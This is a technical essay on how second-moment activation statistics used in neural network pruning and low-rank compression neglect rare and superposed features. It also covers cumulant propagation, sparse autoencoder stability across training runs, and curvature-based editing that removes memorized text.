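The layer's output normally passes through a nonlinear function before the next weight matrix. ReLU never increases a single neuron's error, because changing the neuron's total input by some amount changes its output by at most that amount. How much of the error remains depends on where the input lies, as the next table shows. In the table, z is the input multiplied by a weight of 3, and dropping the weight sets z to zero.

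| Output of the neuron | Mean squared error, always ±0.1 | Mean squared error, ±10 once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ReLU(z − 1) | 0 | 0.042 |
| tanh(z) | 0.085 | 0.0001 |

The ReLU neuron activates only when its total input exceeds 1. The small input never reaches that threshold, so removing its weight has no effect, while the rare input sometimes raises the output to 29. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) passes the small errors almost unchanged but cuts the large one from 30 to 1, because its output never exceeds 1 in size. After tanh, the weight on the small input matters about 850 times more by mean squared error. A layer-wise score therefore can't predict which of two equal errors will matter more downstream, even on average.

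A nonlinearity can also turn a difference that was invisible at one layer into a difference in second moments at the next. Take the function z + ½z², and now let z be the input itself. The mean square of the output is

E[z²] + E[z³] + ¼E[z⁴].

The second moment of the output is 0.010025 for the input that is always ±0.1 and 0.26 for the rare one. The compression methods measure A separately at each layer, so they don't need to predict it from the layer before. Predicting it would require the third and fourth moments of the input. With two such functions in a row, we would need moments up to the eighth, and the highest order doubles with each further function.

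### Cumulants

*Cumulants* describe a distribution by how it departs from a Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. When the mean is zero, the third cumulant of a single variable is E[x³] and the fourth is E[x⁴] − 3E[x²]². For several variables, a third-order cumulant measures how three of them vary together beyond what their pairs account for. Every cumulant above the second is zero for a Gaussian. The fourth cumulant is −0.0002 for the input that is always ±0.1 and almost 1 for the rare input.

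In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) built a task that requires cumulants above second order. Its two classes of points in a plane have the same mean and covariance, but third-order cumulants of opposite sign. A network trained on the points themselves classified about 96% correctly. A version trained on each class's mean and covariance instead of individual points, updating these from layer to layer, did no better than chance. Adding the third-order cumulants at the first layer brought its performance close to the ordinary network's.

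A one-dimensional example shows how the network can use higher-order differences between classes. Suppose x in class P is 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise, and class Q is its mirror image. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but the third cumulant is 1.5 for P and −1.5 for Q. After applying the function x + ½x², which Fischer and colleagues also used, the mean is 0.5 in both classes, but the mean square is 3.31 for P and 0.31 for Q. This nonlinearity has turned the third-order difference into a second-order one, and another can turn that into a difference in means, which a final linear layer can detect.

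Pooling the classes can hide information too. In another task, both classes had mean zero and each coordinate had variance 0.3, but the covariance between the coordinates was 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. In the pooled data, the two covariances cancel and the coordinates look uncorrelated. Networks that Fischer and colleagues trained with the separate covariances were at least 91% accurate, compared with a possible 97.5%. The A that a compression method records is likewise pooled over the whole calibration set.

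### How much do natural data depend on higher orders?

Fischer and colleagues trained networks on the real MNIST digits and got about 94% accuracy on the real test images. When they instead drew each digit's training images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images of that digit, accuracy was only 2.4 points lower.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained only on means and covariances scored 37.6%, slightly better than the 34.8% of networks trained on the images. But these were plain fully connected networks, which are poor at recognizing photographs. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Refinetti and colleagues in which removing each class's higher-order cumulants from the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the test accuracy of stronger networks by up to 65 points.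 The better a network is at a complex task, the less safe it seems to assume that second moments capture all the information it uses.

Székely and colleagues also studied how hard this information is to learn. They used two classes of inputs in d dimensions. The first is Gaussian noise, and the second has a different distribution along one hidden direction. They whitened the second class so that both have the identity matrix as their covariance. Neither principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, nor a linear network can distinguish the two.

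With unlimited computation, about d examples are enough to tell them apart. A broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d², according to an analysis that rests partly on an unproved conjecture. In the experiments, neural networks succeeded with a number of examples that grew roughly as d². Networks whose first layer was random and fixed did no better than guessing with that much data, so learning the features was essential.

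If a layer's inputs looked like a mixture of these classes, A would be the identity matrix. Wanda would then rank weights by size alone, and whitened truncation would reduce to the plain singular value decomposition. Either method might still keep the important direction, because training may have given it large weights, but the activation statistics would not help protect it.

### Predicting the distribution layer by layer

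If higher-order cumulants matter, a natural step is to keep more of them and calculate how each layer transforms them. The second-order version of this calculation is well established. A linear layer with weight matrix W changes the covariance Σ to WΣWᵀ, and this is exact for any input distribution. For the nonlinear step, *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives formulas for several common activation functions, assuming Gaussian inputs.

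For an input with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their formula predicts a mean ReLU output of 0.399σ. Both of our example inputs have σ = 0.1, so the prediction for each is 0.04. The correct value is 0.05 for the input that is always ±0.1, so the prediction is 20% too low. For the rare input, the correct value is 0.0005, so the prediction is 80 times the true value.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the calculation to cumulants of any order. They study multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weight matrices with simple nonlinear functions, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They aim to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input.

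*Cumulant propagation* starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and carries them forward up to a maximum order K. At a weight matrix, it multiplies each cumulant of order k by k copies of the weights, and this step is exact. At a nonlinear function, it expands the function in polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, then adds up the ways in which the incoming cumulants can combine to produce each outgoing one. It cuts off this sum, so the result is approximate.

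Wu and colleagues calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately, from expansions of powers of the function. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, and the powers of this covariance in the sum shrink quickly. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For odd K, they also carry one number that summarizes the next order. With these corrections, the mean squared error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ in sufficiently wide networks, whereas the error stopped falling with width when they were left out.

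They compared the method with sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. At width 256 and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions' mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with 4. With 8 hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The unoptimized code also often took longer to run than sampling.

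Higher orders also take far more memory. At width 256, the full set of third-order cumulants has about 16.8 million entries and the fourth-order set about 4.3 billion. At width 4,096, the third-order set has about 69 billion. Wu and colleagues' setting allows them to store the largest set as products of smaller pieces, which reduces its size by a factor of n. The cumulants of real activations may not have such a compact form, so it isn't surprising that practical compression methods stop at second order.

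### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They tracked cumulants up to third order, which took about as much arithmetic as sampling with 5,695 inputs. A sample of that size usually misses events rarer than one in 5,695.

For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about 1.8 in a million, the typical error of cumulant propagation was under 30% of the true probability, while that of sampling was about ten times the true probability. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

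This shows that a few low-order statistics can describe rare events well when the distribution is close to Gaussian. The rare input in our example is not close to Gaussian. If we rescale it to have variance 1, its fourth moment is 10,000 and its sixth is 100 million, compared with 3 and 15 for a Gaussian. Each further even moment is 10,000 times larger than the one before, so a description that uses only the lowest moments will miss most of what distinguishes this input.

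Combinations of conditions cause a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a harmful output that requires three internal conditions to hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the output has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Finding the output by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

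The calculation requires the conditions to be independent, which second moments can't establish. Suppose each condition is represented by an activation that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The off-diagonal entries of A give the probability that each pair of conditions holds together, here 10⁻¹². But the probability that all three hold could be anything from zero to 10⁻¹², and that upper limit is a million times the value independence implies. A third-order cumulant would determine this probability.

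### Why trained networks remain out of reach

Random weights mix many inputs, which keeps activations close to Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can select weights that make particular higher-order deviations important. Tracking every deviation is impossible, since at width 256 the sixth-order cumulants have about 281 trillion entries. The proposed solution is to give the algorithm "advice" on which deviations to track and to update that advice at each step of training, but nobody has yet shown how to do this in general.

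Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the method loses accuracy as the weights become less random. It is also hard to apply to real data, because the calculation needs a formula for the input distribution, and for text we have only examples.

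These difficulties are compatible with Fischer and colleagues' finding that second-order propagation stayed fairly accurate in trained networks, because those networks were small and the tests measured overall accuracy and the general shape of the output distribution. An input that appears once in 10,000 cases would barely affect either measurement. The Alignment Research Center's standard is much stricter, since it wants estimates that keep improving with more computation and that include very rare behaviour.

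By that standard, progress on trained networks has been slow. In January 2026, Hilton reported in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model the Alignment Research Center (ARC) more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that substantial work on a 432-parameter model had not succeeded. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June, says that the group still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure.

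Later results also cover problems without learned parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several such problems, all drawn from random mathematical settings.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that beat sampling by a logarithmic factor on certain problems. One of these is estimating the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, where the speedup holds even in the worst case. Hilton and colleagues had conjectured that such a speedup is always possible, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The weaker conjecture, that some method of this kind can always at least match sampling, remains open.

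A richer description can still leave out important information. Among all Gaussian distributions, the one with the same mean and covariance as the data has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from them, so second moments already give the best Gaussian summary by that measure. But the divergence is an average, so even a more flexible description chosen to minimize it can neglect rare cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might help predict whether a model will do something catastrophic but be almost useless for describing its activations on typical inputs. The article describes finding a measure of fit that would preserve such a feature as one of the main open questions.

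## Rare and superposed features under second-moment weighting

The rare input in the earlier examples had a coordinate of its own. In a network that uses superposition, features share coordinates, so we need to know how much each one contributes to the second moment A. Suppose a layer's input is

x = Σᵢ sᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and sᵢ is its strength on the current input. The strength is zero unless the feature fires, which happens with probability pᵢ. It is then aᵢ or −aᵢ with equal chances, independently of the other features. The product xxᵀ contains a term sᵢsⱼfᵢfⱼᵀ for every pair of features. When i and j differ, sᵢsⱼ averages to zero because the signs are independent. The average of sᵢ² is pᵢaᵢ², so

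A = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ² fᵢfᵢᵀ.

The formula holds even when the directions overlap.

Random signs are a simplification, since researchers usually treat a feature's strength as zero or positive. If every nonzero strength is positive, pᵢ becomes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and A gains the term μμᵀ, where μ is the mean activation. For a rare feature, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1, so its own term hardly changes.

### Frequency times squared strength

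Substituting this A into the layer error gives

E‖Δx‖² = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ² ‖Δfᵢ‖².

The last factor is the squared error in the output when feature i fires with strength 1. This error is weighted by the feature's frequency times its squared strength. If two features both fire with strength 1, one on one token in ten and the other on one token in 100,000, their weights are 0.1 and 0.00001. A compression method can therefore cause 10,000 times as much squared error when the rare feature fires and still add the same amount to the predicted error.

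The activation second moment weights a feature without regard to its effect later in the network. A frequent feature that marks commas can therefore outweigh a rare one that determines whether a program deletes a file. The gradient second moment G only partly corrects this, because it averages over all tokens, so a large effect on a few of them adds little.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses synthetic data designed to imitate real activations, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The features' firing probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, and their strength doesn't depend on how often they fire. By the formula, the rarest half of the features contributes only 0.7% of the trace of A.

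Part of a rare feature's signal can survive truncation if the feature overlaps with a frequent one. Suppose the two features above are 72 degrees apart, like neighbours in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, and the layer passes its input through unchanged. Whitened truncation to rank 1 keeps a direction almost identical to the frequent feature's. When the rare feature fires, 31% of its strength survives, but along the frequent feature's direction, so later layers cannot distinguish it from a weak instance of the frequent feature. Yet the average squared error is only about 0.000009.

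Low-rank truncation is the clearest threat to rare features because it removes whole directions. The compensation in SparseGPT and GPTQ can shift error onto rare features. Thousands of features may contribute to each mean square in Wanda's scores, so a rare feature barely changes it. Wanda therefore gives rare features almost no specific protection, but it doesn't specifically damage them either. Magnitude pruning ignores A, so there is no reason from the formula to expect frequency to matter there. Methods that use A should therefore favor frequent features over rare ones more than methods that don't.

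In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) apply the same layer error to *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary vector as a feature. Gupte and colleagues prove that pruning raises an existing autoencoder's root mean square reconstruction error by at most (1 + L) times the root mean square layer error, where L is the largest factor by which the autoencoder can stretch the difference between two inputs.

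The guarantee is reassuring about typical inputs, but it only bounds the average error by ε², and the error on inputs of probability p can still be as large as ε²/p. Gupte and colleagues note that an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of the features behaving incorrectly.

### Three features in a plane

Even for frequent features, A does not determine the directions. Take three equally frequent and equally strong features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

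f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The squares of the first entries add up to 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2, and so do the squares of the second entries, 0 + ¾ + ¾. The products of first and second entries cancel. So

A = (3/2)pa² I,

where I is the identity matrix. Whitening only multiplies every input by the same number, which leaves the ranking of directions unchanged. If we rotate all three features by any angle, A stays the same. Two features at right angles, each with 1.5 times the weight, also give this A, as does a round Gaussian cloud with no features at all. From A alone we can't tell where the features are or how many there are.

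The ambiguity is general. Let B be the matrix whose columns are √pᵢ·aᵢfᵢ, so that A = BBᵀ. For any rotation Q, (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = A, so the columns of BQ are another set of features that gives the same A. Because Q mixes the features with one another, the new set can differ in the features' strengths and the angles between them, as well as in orientation.

### What non-Gaussian and sparse data add

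*Independent component analysis* uses information beyond second moments to choose the rotation. One common version first whitens the data, then looks for the directions with the largest fourth cumulant. Suppose two independent features at right angles each fire 1% of the time, with random sign and a fixed strength that gives each variance 1. The variance is 1 in every direction, but the fourth cumulant is 97 along either feature and 48.5 halfway between them. The method requires the features to be independent, with at most one Gaussian, and its basic form can't find more features than there are dimensions.

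The three features in the plane violate that last condition, and their symmetry makes them unusually hard to detect. With random signs, their fourth cumulant is also the same in every direction, and differences first appear at sixth order. If the strengths are always positive, differences already appear at third order.

*Sparse coding* searches for a set of vectors, called a dictionary, from which each input can be rebuilt using as few vectors as possible. If the three features each fire 1% of the time, 99% of the nonzero inputs contain exactly one of them and lie on one of three lines through the origin. Rebuilding one of these inputs takes one vector from the correct dictionary but two from a dictionary rotated by 30 degrees. Sparse coding can therefore find the lines even though A is the same for every rotation.

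This works only while few features fire together. Because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, an input containing the first two features is identical to one containing the third with a negative sign. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for avoiding this ambiguity. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent (one is a weighted sum of the others). If the spark is greater than 2m, no input has two different descriptions with at most m vectors each. The spark of the triple is 3, so descriptions with one vector are unique, but descriptions with two need not be.

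For a dictionary of thousands of vectors, checking every combination is impractical. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore impose conditions only on the combinations that occur in the data. They show that independent training runs should find nearly the same dictionary and the same active features if four conditions hold:

- the reconstruction error is low;
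- the data cover the activation space densely;
- features that fire together have nearly perpendicular directions;
- features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

Rare features make the second condition hard to meet. In a sample of 1.5 million tokens, a feature that fires once per million tokens appears about 1.5 times.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement about which features are active. For some dictionaries, two autoencoders can use the same vectors and reconstruct the data equally well but disagree on some inputs. All these results concern agreement between training runs, and two runs could agree on features that the network doesn't use.

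### Sparse autoencoders also favour frequent features

Sparse autoencoders learn by minimizing the average squared reconstruction error while limiting how many features fire. Omitting feature i adds roughly pᵢaᵢ² to that error, the same weight the feature has in A. Training can single out one of the rotations consistent with A, but it still gives rare features little weight.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on their synthetic data, where the correct directions are known. When every feature fired equally often, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, it recovered 43%, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Yet each type explained about 71% of the variance, which would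 look like reasonable performance on its own.

On real activations, researchers have to compare training runs with each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights. Two runs with dictionaries of 131,000 vectors on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. On the smaller Pythia 160M, the features that fired least often were not found by any other run, although many unshared features fired quite often. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, found a clearer trend in synthetic data, where two runs agreed more closely on features that fired more often.

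Some of this disagreement probably comes from the ambiguity shown in the 120° example. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for features that reappeared in at least 95%. The unstable features still spanned much the same subspace in each run.

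To show how learned features can be unstable across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to one plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. They caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

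### Rare features appear to survive pruning

Borobia and colleagues tested directly whether pruning removes rare features first, using Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted two dictionary vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They then sorted the original model's features into five equal groups by firing rate. The table shows the percentage of features in the rarest and most frequent groups that had a match.

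| Model and share of weights removed | Magnitude, rarest | Magnitude, most frequent | Wanda, rarest | Wanda, most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 76.0 | 14.6 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% | 22.5 | 0.1 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 26.5 | 13.0 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 77.2 | 1.5 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

The rarest features survived better in every condition. The rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1 in 11 of the 17 conditions and −0.8 or lower in 15.

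Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, so deleting weights anywhere tends to disturb them. They suggest that rare features depend on more specialized sets of weights, which pruning is less likely to remove all at once.

The table is weaker evidence about weighting by A, because the pattern also appears under magnitude pruning, so the comparison between methods is more relevant. Compared with magnitude pruning, Wanda multiplied the survival of frequent features by a larger factor than that of rare features in all four rows, as the formula predicts. But frequent features gained more percentage points in only two rows. Neither comparison is decisive, because rare features on Gemma 3 and Llama had little room to improve in some conditions.

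Borobia and colleagues also asked whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They deleted the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the model's predictions. The two groups never differed by more than 1.2%. On the original Gemma 3, for example, the averages were 0.695 and 0.696 nats.

These effects are suspiciously large for single features in a dictionary of 9,216. To delete a feature, Borobia and colleagues replaced the layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction left 37% of the variance unexplained. If they compared the result with the unmodified model, as their description suggests, most of the divergence probably came from reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. Subtracting the divergence caused by reconstruction alone would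 reveal any difference between the groups. Without that correction, the result is weak evidence that survival and causal importance are unrelated.

### The two autoencoders may share a starting point

The matches have a similar problem. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same model matched on only 1.1 to 3.9% of features, while an autoencoder trained on the original model matched one trained on a lightly pruned model on 50 to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their comparison captures real effects of pruning, but a pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself, so the high match rate needs another explanation.

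The most likely explanation is the shared seed. Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, which implies that both dictionaries began as the same random vectors. A vector changes only when it receives a gradient during training, and the vector for a rarely active feature receives few. Its two copies could therefore stay close to their starting point and match regardless of how the model changed. Vectors for frequent features would move further and match less often. This would produce the pattern in the table, but it is an inference from the reported match rates, and Borobia and colleagues did not test it.

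Two vectors can drift from a common start and still match. If each keeps a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that start and they drift in perpendicular directions, their similarity to each other is 0.85² ≈ 0.72, enough to count as a match. Korznikov and colleagues observed that dictionary vectors tend to stay near their initial values, even after the loss has levelled off. When they forced each vector to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, the autoencoders lost only about 6% of their explained variance.

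Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on the shared seed.

Borobia and colleagues advise engineers who care about particular features, such as safety-relevant ones, to check how often those features fire, because rare features are more likely to survive. If the matches mostly reflect a common starting point, this advice could give engineers false confidence.

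### One dictionary before and after compression

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoids the problem of seeds by using a single autoencoder. Duan ran the same text through the original and compressed models, passed both sets of activations through this autoencoder, and calculated the correlation between each feature's strengths before and after compression. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation exceeded 0.9. When the weights were rounded to 6 bits, 62.4% of features survived on Pythia-70M and 51.3% on Gemma-2-2B.

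Frequent features again did worse in both models, and also under magnitude pruning that removed 16 to 18% of the weights. A common starting point can't explain this result, so it may have exaggerated the pattern in Borobia and colleagues' results without creating all of it. A feature's peak strength was the best single predictor of survival. On Gemma, survival rose from 5% in the quarter of features with the lowest peaks to 92% in the quarter with the highest. Duan argues that compression adds a disturbance that blurs weak signals more easily than strong ones.

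This result is inconclusive for two reasons. First, Duan counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excludes 56% of the Gemma dictionary and 83% of the Pythia one, so the rarest features remain untested. Second, neither rounding to nearest nor magnitude pruning uses activations, so the experiment tests whether rare features are fragile in general, not whether weighting by A damages them.

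### Rare diseases

Medical imaging gives the opposite result. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned up to 95% of the weights from two kinds of image network that identify conditions in chest X-rays and skin photographs. The X-ray collection has 44,625 training images labelled as showing no disease but only 88 of its rarest condition, air trapped in the centre of the chest. For each condition, they measured average precision, which summarizes how well a network ranks images with the condition above those without it.

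Under all four pruning methods, rarer conditions generally reached a 20% loss of precision earlier and lost more precision overall. Khalid and colleagues call this *long-tail forgetting*, a term they credit to a 2023 study by Holste and colleagues. The pattern resembles the loss of infrequent facts that K-FAC editing causes in language models.

The pruning scores make it unlikely that activation statistics are to blame here:

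| Method | Data used to choose weights | Training after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No |
| Magnitude | None | No |
| SNIP: size of weight × gradient | Gradients of the loss | Yes |
| GraSP: weight × (Hessian × gradient) | First and second derivatives of the loss | Yes |

None of these methods uses the second moment of the activations, and even random deletion hurt rare conditions more than common ones. SNIP preserved rare conditions best, but the comparison can't separate the effect of its score from the effect of the training that followed.

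Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks learn several redundant ways to recognize common diseases, but recognize a rare disease through a few pathways that pruning can easily break. A simpler possibility is that a network trained on only 88 examples of a condition can barely recognize it, so any disturbance is enough to cause errors.

This does not directly contradict Borobia and colleagues, because a network may recognize a rare disease from a combination of common features, each of which survives with a little damage. The studies also measure different outcomes: whether a direction reappears in a new dictionary, whether a feature keeps its pattern of activity, and whether the final prediction is correct.

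### Separating the explanations

To test the role of the seed, researchers could train two autoencoders from the same seed on two unrelated models with activations of the same width. There is no reason to expect one model's features to reappear at the same position in the other's dictionary. If the rare vectors still match, the matching procedure is measuring their shared initialization. Repeating the original comparison with different seeds would show how much of the apparent survival remains.

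Testing the effect of A requires changing a feature's frequency in the calibration set without changing the model. Researchers could fix one dictionary, choose features with similar strengths and effects on the output, and prune the model with calibration sets in which a given feature fires on one token in 100, one in 10,000 or never. They should include random and magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and low-rank truncation, and measure the damage only on inputs where the feature is active. At one token in 100,000, collecting 100 such inputs from ordinary text takes about 10 million tokens, so it would be easier to search for suitable text.

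If second-moment weighting is responsible, features that appear more often in the calibration data should suffer less damage. This effect should be clearest under low-rank truncation and SparseGPT, and absent under random or magnitude pruning. If redundancy or weak learning is responsible, the damage should depend mainly on how often the feature appeared in training, whatever the compression method. If Borobia and colleagues are right about shared weights, rare features, including those that fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, should suffer less damage than frequent ones even under magnitude pruning.

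## Curvature-ordered weight components and the search for mechanisms

Anything a network does rarely counts for little in an average over data. This is a drawback for compression, but Merullo and colleagues take advantage of it. A language model needs the weights that store a memorized passage only when it processes that passage, so these weights should matter little on average. Deleting the directions in weight space that matter least should then remove memorized text and leave general abilities mostly intact.

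### Deleting the flattest components

Merullo and colleagues edit one weight matrix W at a time. They compute A and G over about 20 million tokens of training text, drawing the labels for G from the model's own predictions. They then find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and rewrite W as

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each coefficient Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly W maps input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. K-FAC estimates the curvature along this component as λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by this product, keep just enough of the top ones to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

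Suppose G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and A has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Their four pairwise products are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The first makes up 90% of the total, so a 60% threshold keeps that component and deletes the other three. The rule deletes many components when a few products make up most of the total.

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. Merullo and colleagues edited two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 and kept 60% of the curvature. They chose these settings using 500 passages that the model had memorized from its training text, then tested the edit on 500 other memorized passages and on 512 historical quotations. A passage counts as recited only if the model reproduces every token of its ending.

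They compared the edit with two others. The first, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given list of passages. The second, plain singular value truncation, uses no activations or gradients.

| Model and edit | Training passages recited, % | Quotations recited, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
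| 7B, singular value truncation | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 1B, no edit | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, singular value truncation | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |

The K-FAC edit nearly eliminated exact recitation in the 7B model but raised perplexity by 20%. It worked far better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which neither method had used. The memories may not be gone, however. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the edited model's average run of correctly recited tokens grew from 6.6 to 13.3, and they don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

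### Which abilities went with the memories

The edited 7B model lost some abilities much more than others.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0% to 64.8% |
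| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The ranges in the table leave out some larger losses. On a multi-step arithmetic test, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of its original value. BalancedSubnet lowered the same score only to 27.2%, which suggests that the K-FAC edit damages arithmetic in particular. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized the sums or computes them with precise mechanisms that it uses for few other inputs.

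Across 26 factual relations, accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by only a few points on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the least frequent, such as a company's chief executive. This fits the formula for A, in which a feature's weight is proportional to its frequency. However, the frequency order is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The model may also have learned the rare facts less firmly, in which case any edit of this strength might have damaged them.

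### What the data summary added

On the 7B model, singular value truncation, which doesn't use A or G, did as well as the K-FAC edit. Their results differ by 2 of the 500 training passages and about 7 of the 512 quotations, and truncation left perplexity slightly lower. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular directions line up with its strongest inputs, which would explain this, but they didn't measure the alignment.

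The data summary did help on the 1B model. At similar perplexity, the K-FAC edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for truncation, a gap too large to be noise. It also helped on a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained with wrong labels on 10% of the images. The network reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels before editing and 3.5% after either edit. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after truncation. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC, but only to 67.8% with truncation.

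In these comparisons, Merullo and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best truncation for the 7B model edited only layer 21, so the methods also differ in where they act. Their benchmark tables omit truncation, so they don't show whether it also spares logic and damages arithmetic. If it does, the ordering of tasks would reflect how fragile each ability is, and curvature would not be needed to explain it.

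Both edits need some labelled examples. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a companion article to the study, acknowledges that the K-FAC edit needs a small set of known memorized passages for choosing where to edit and how strongly.

### Dilution, not cancellation

Earlier work had linked memorization to high curvature rather than low. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy) identified memorized images by the curvature of the loss around each image, averaged over training. This curvature is with respect to the input, but a similar argument applies to the weights. A small change to the weights that store a passage can stop the model from reproducing it exactly.

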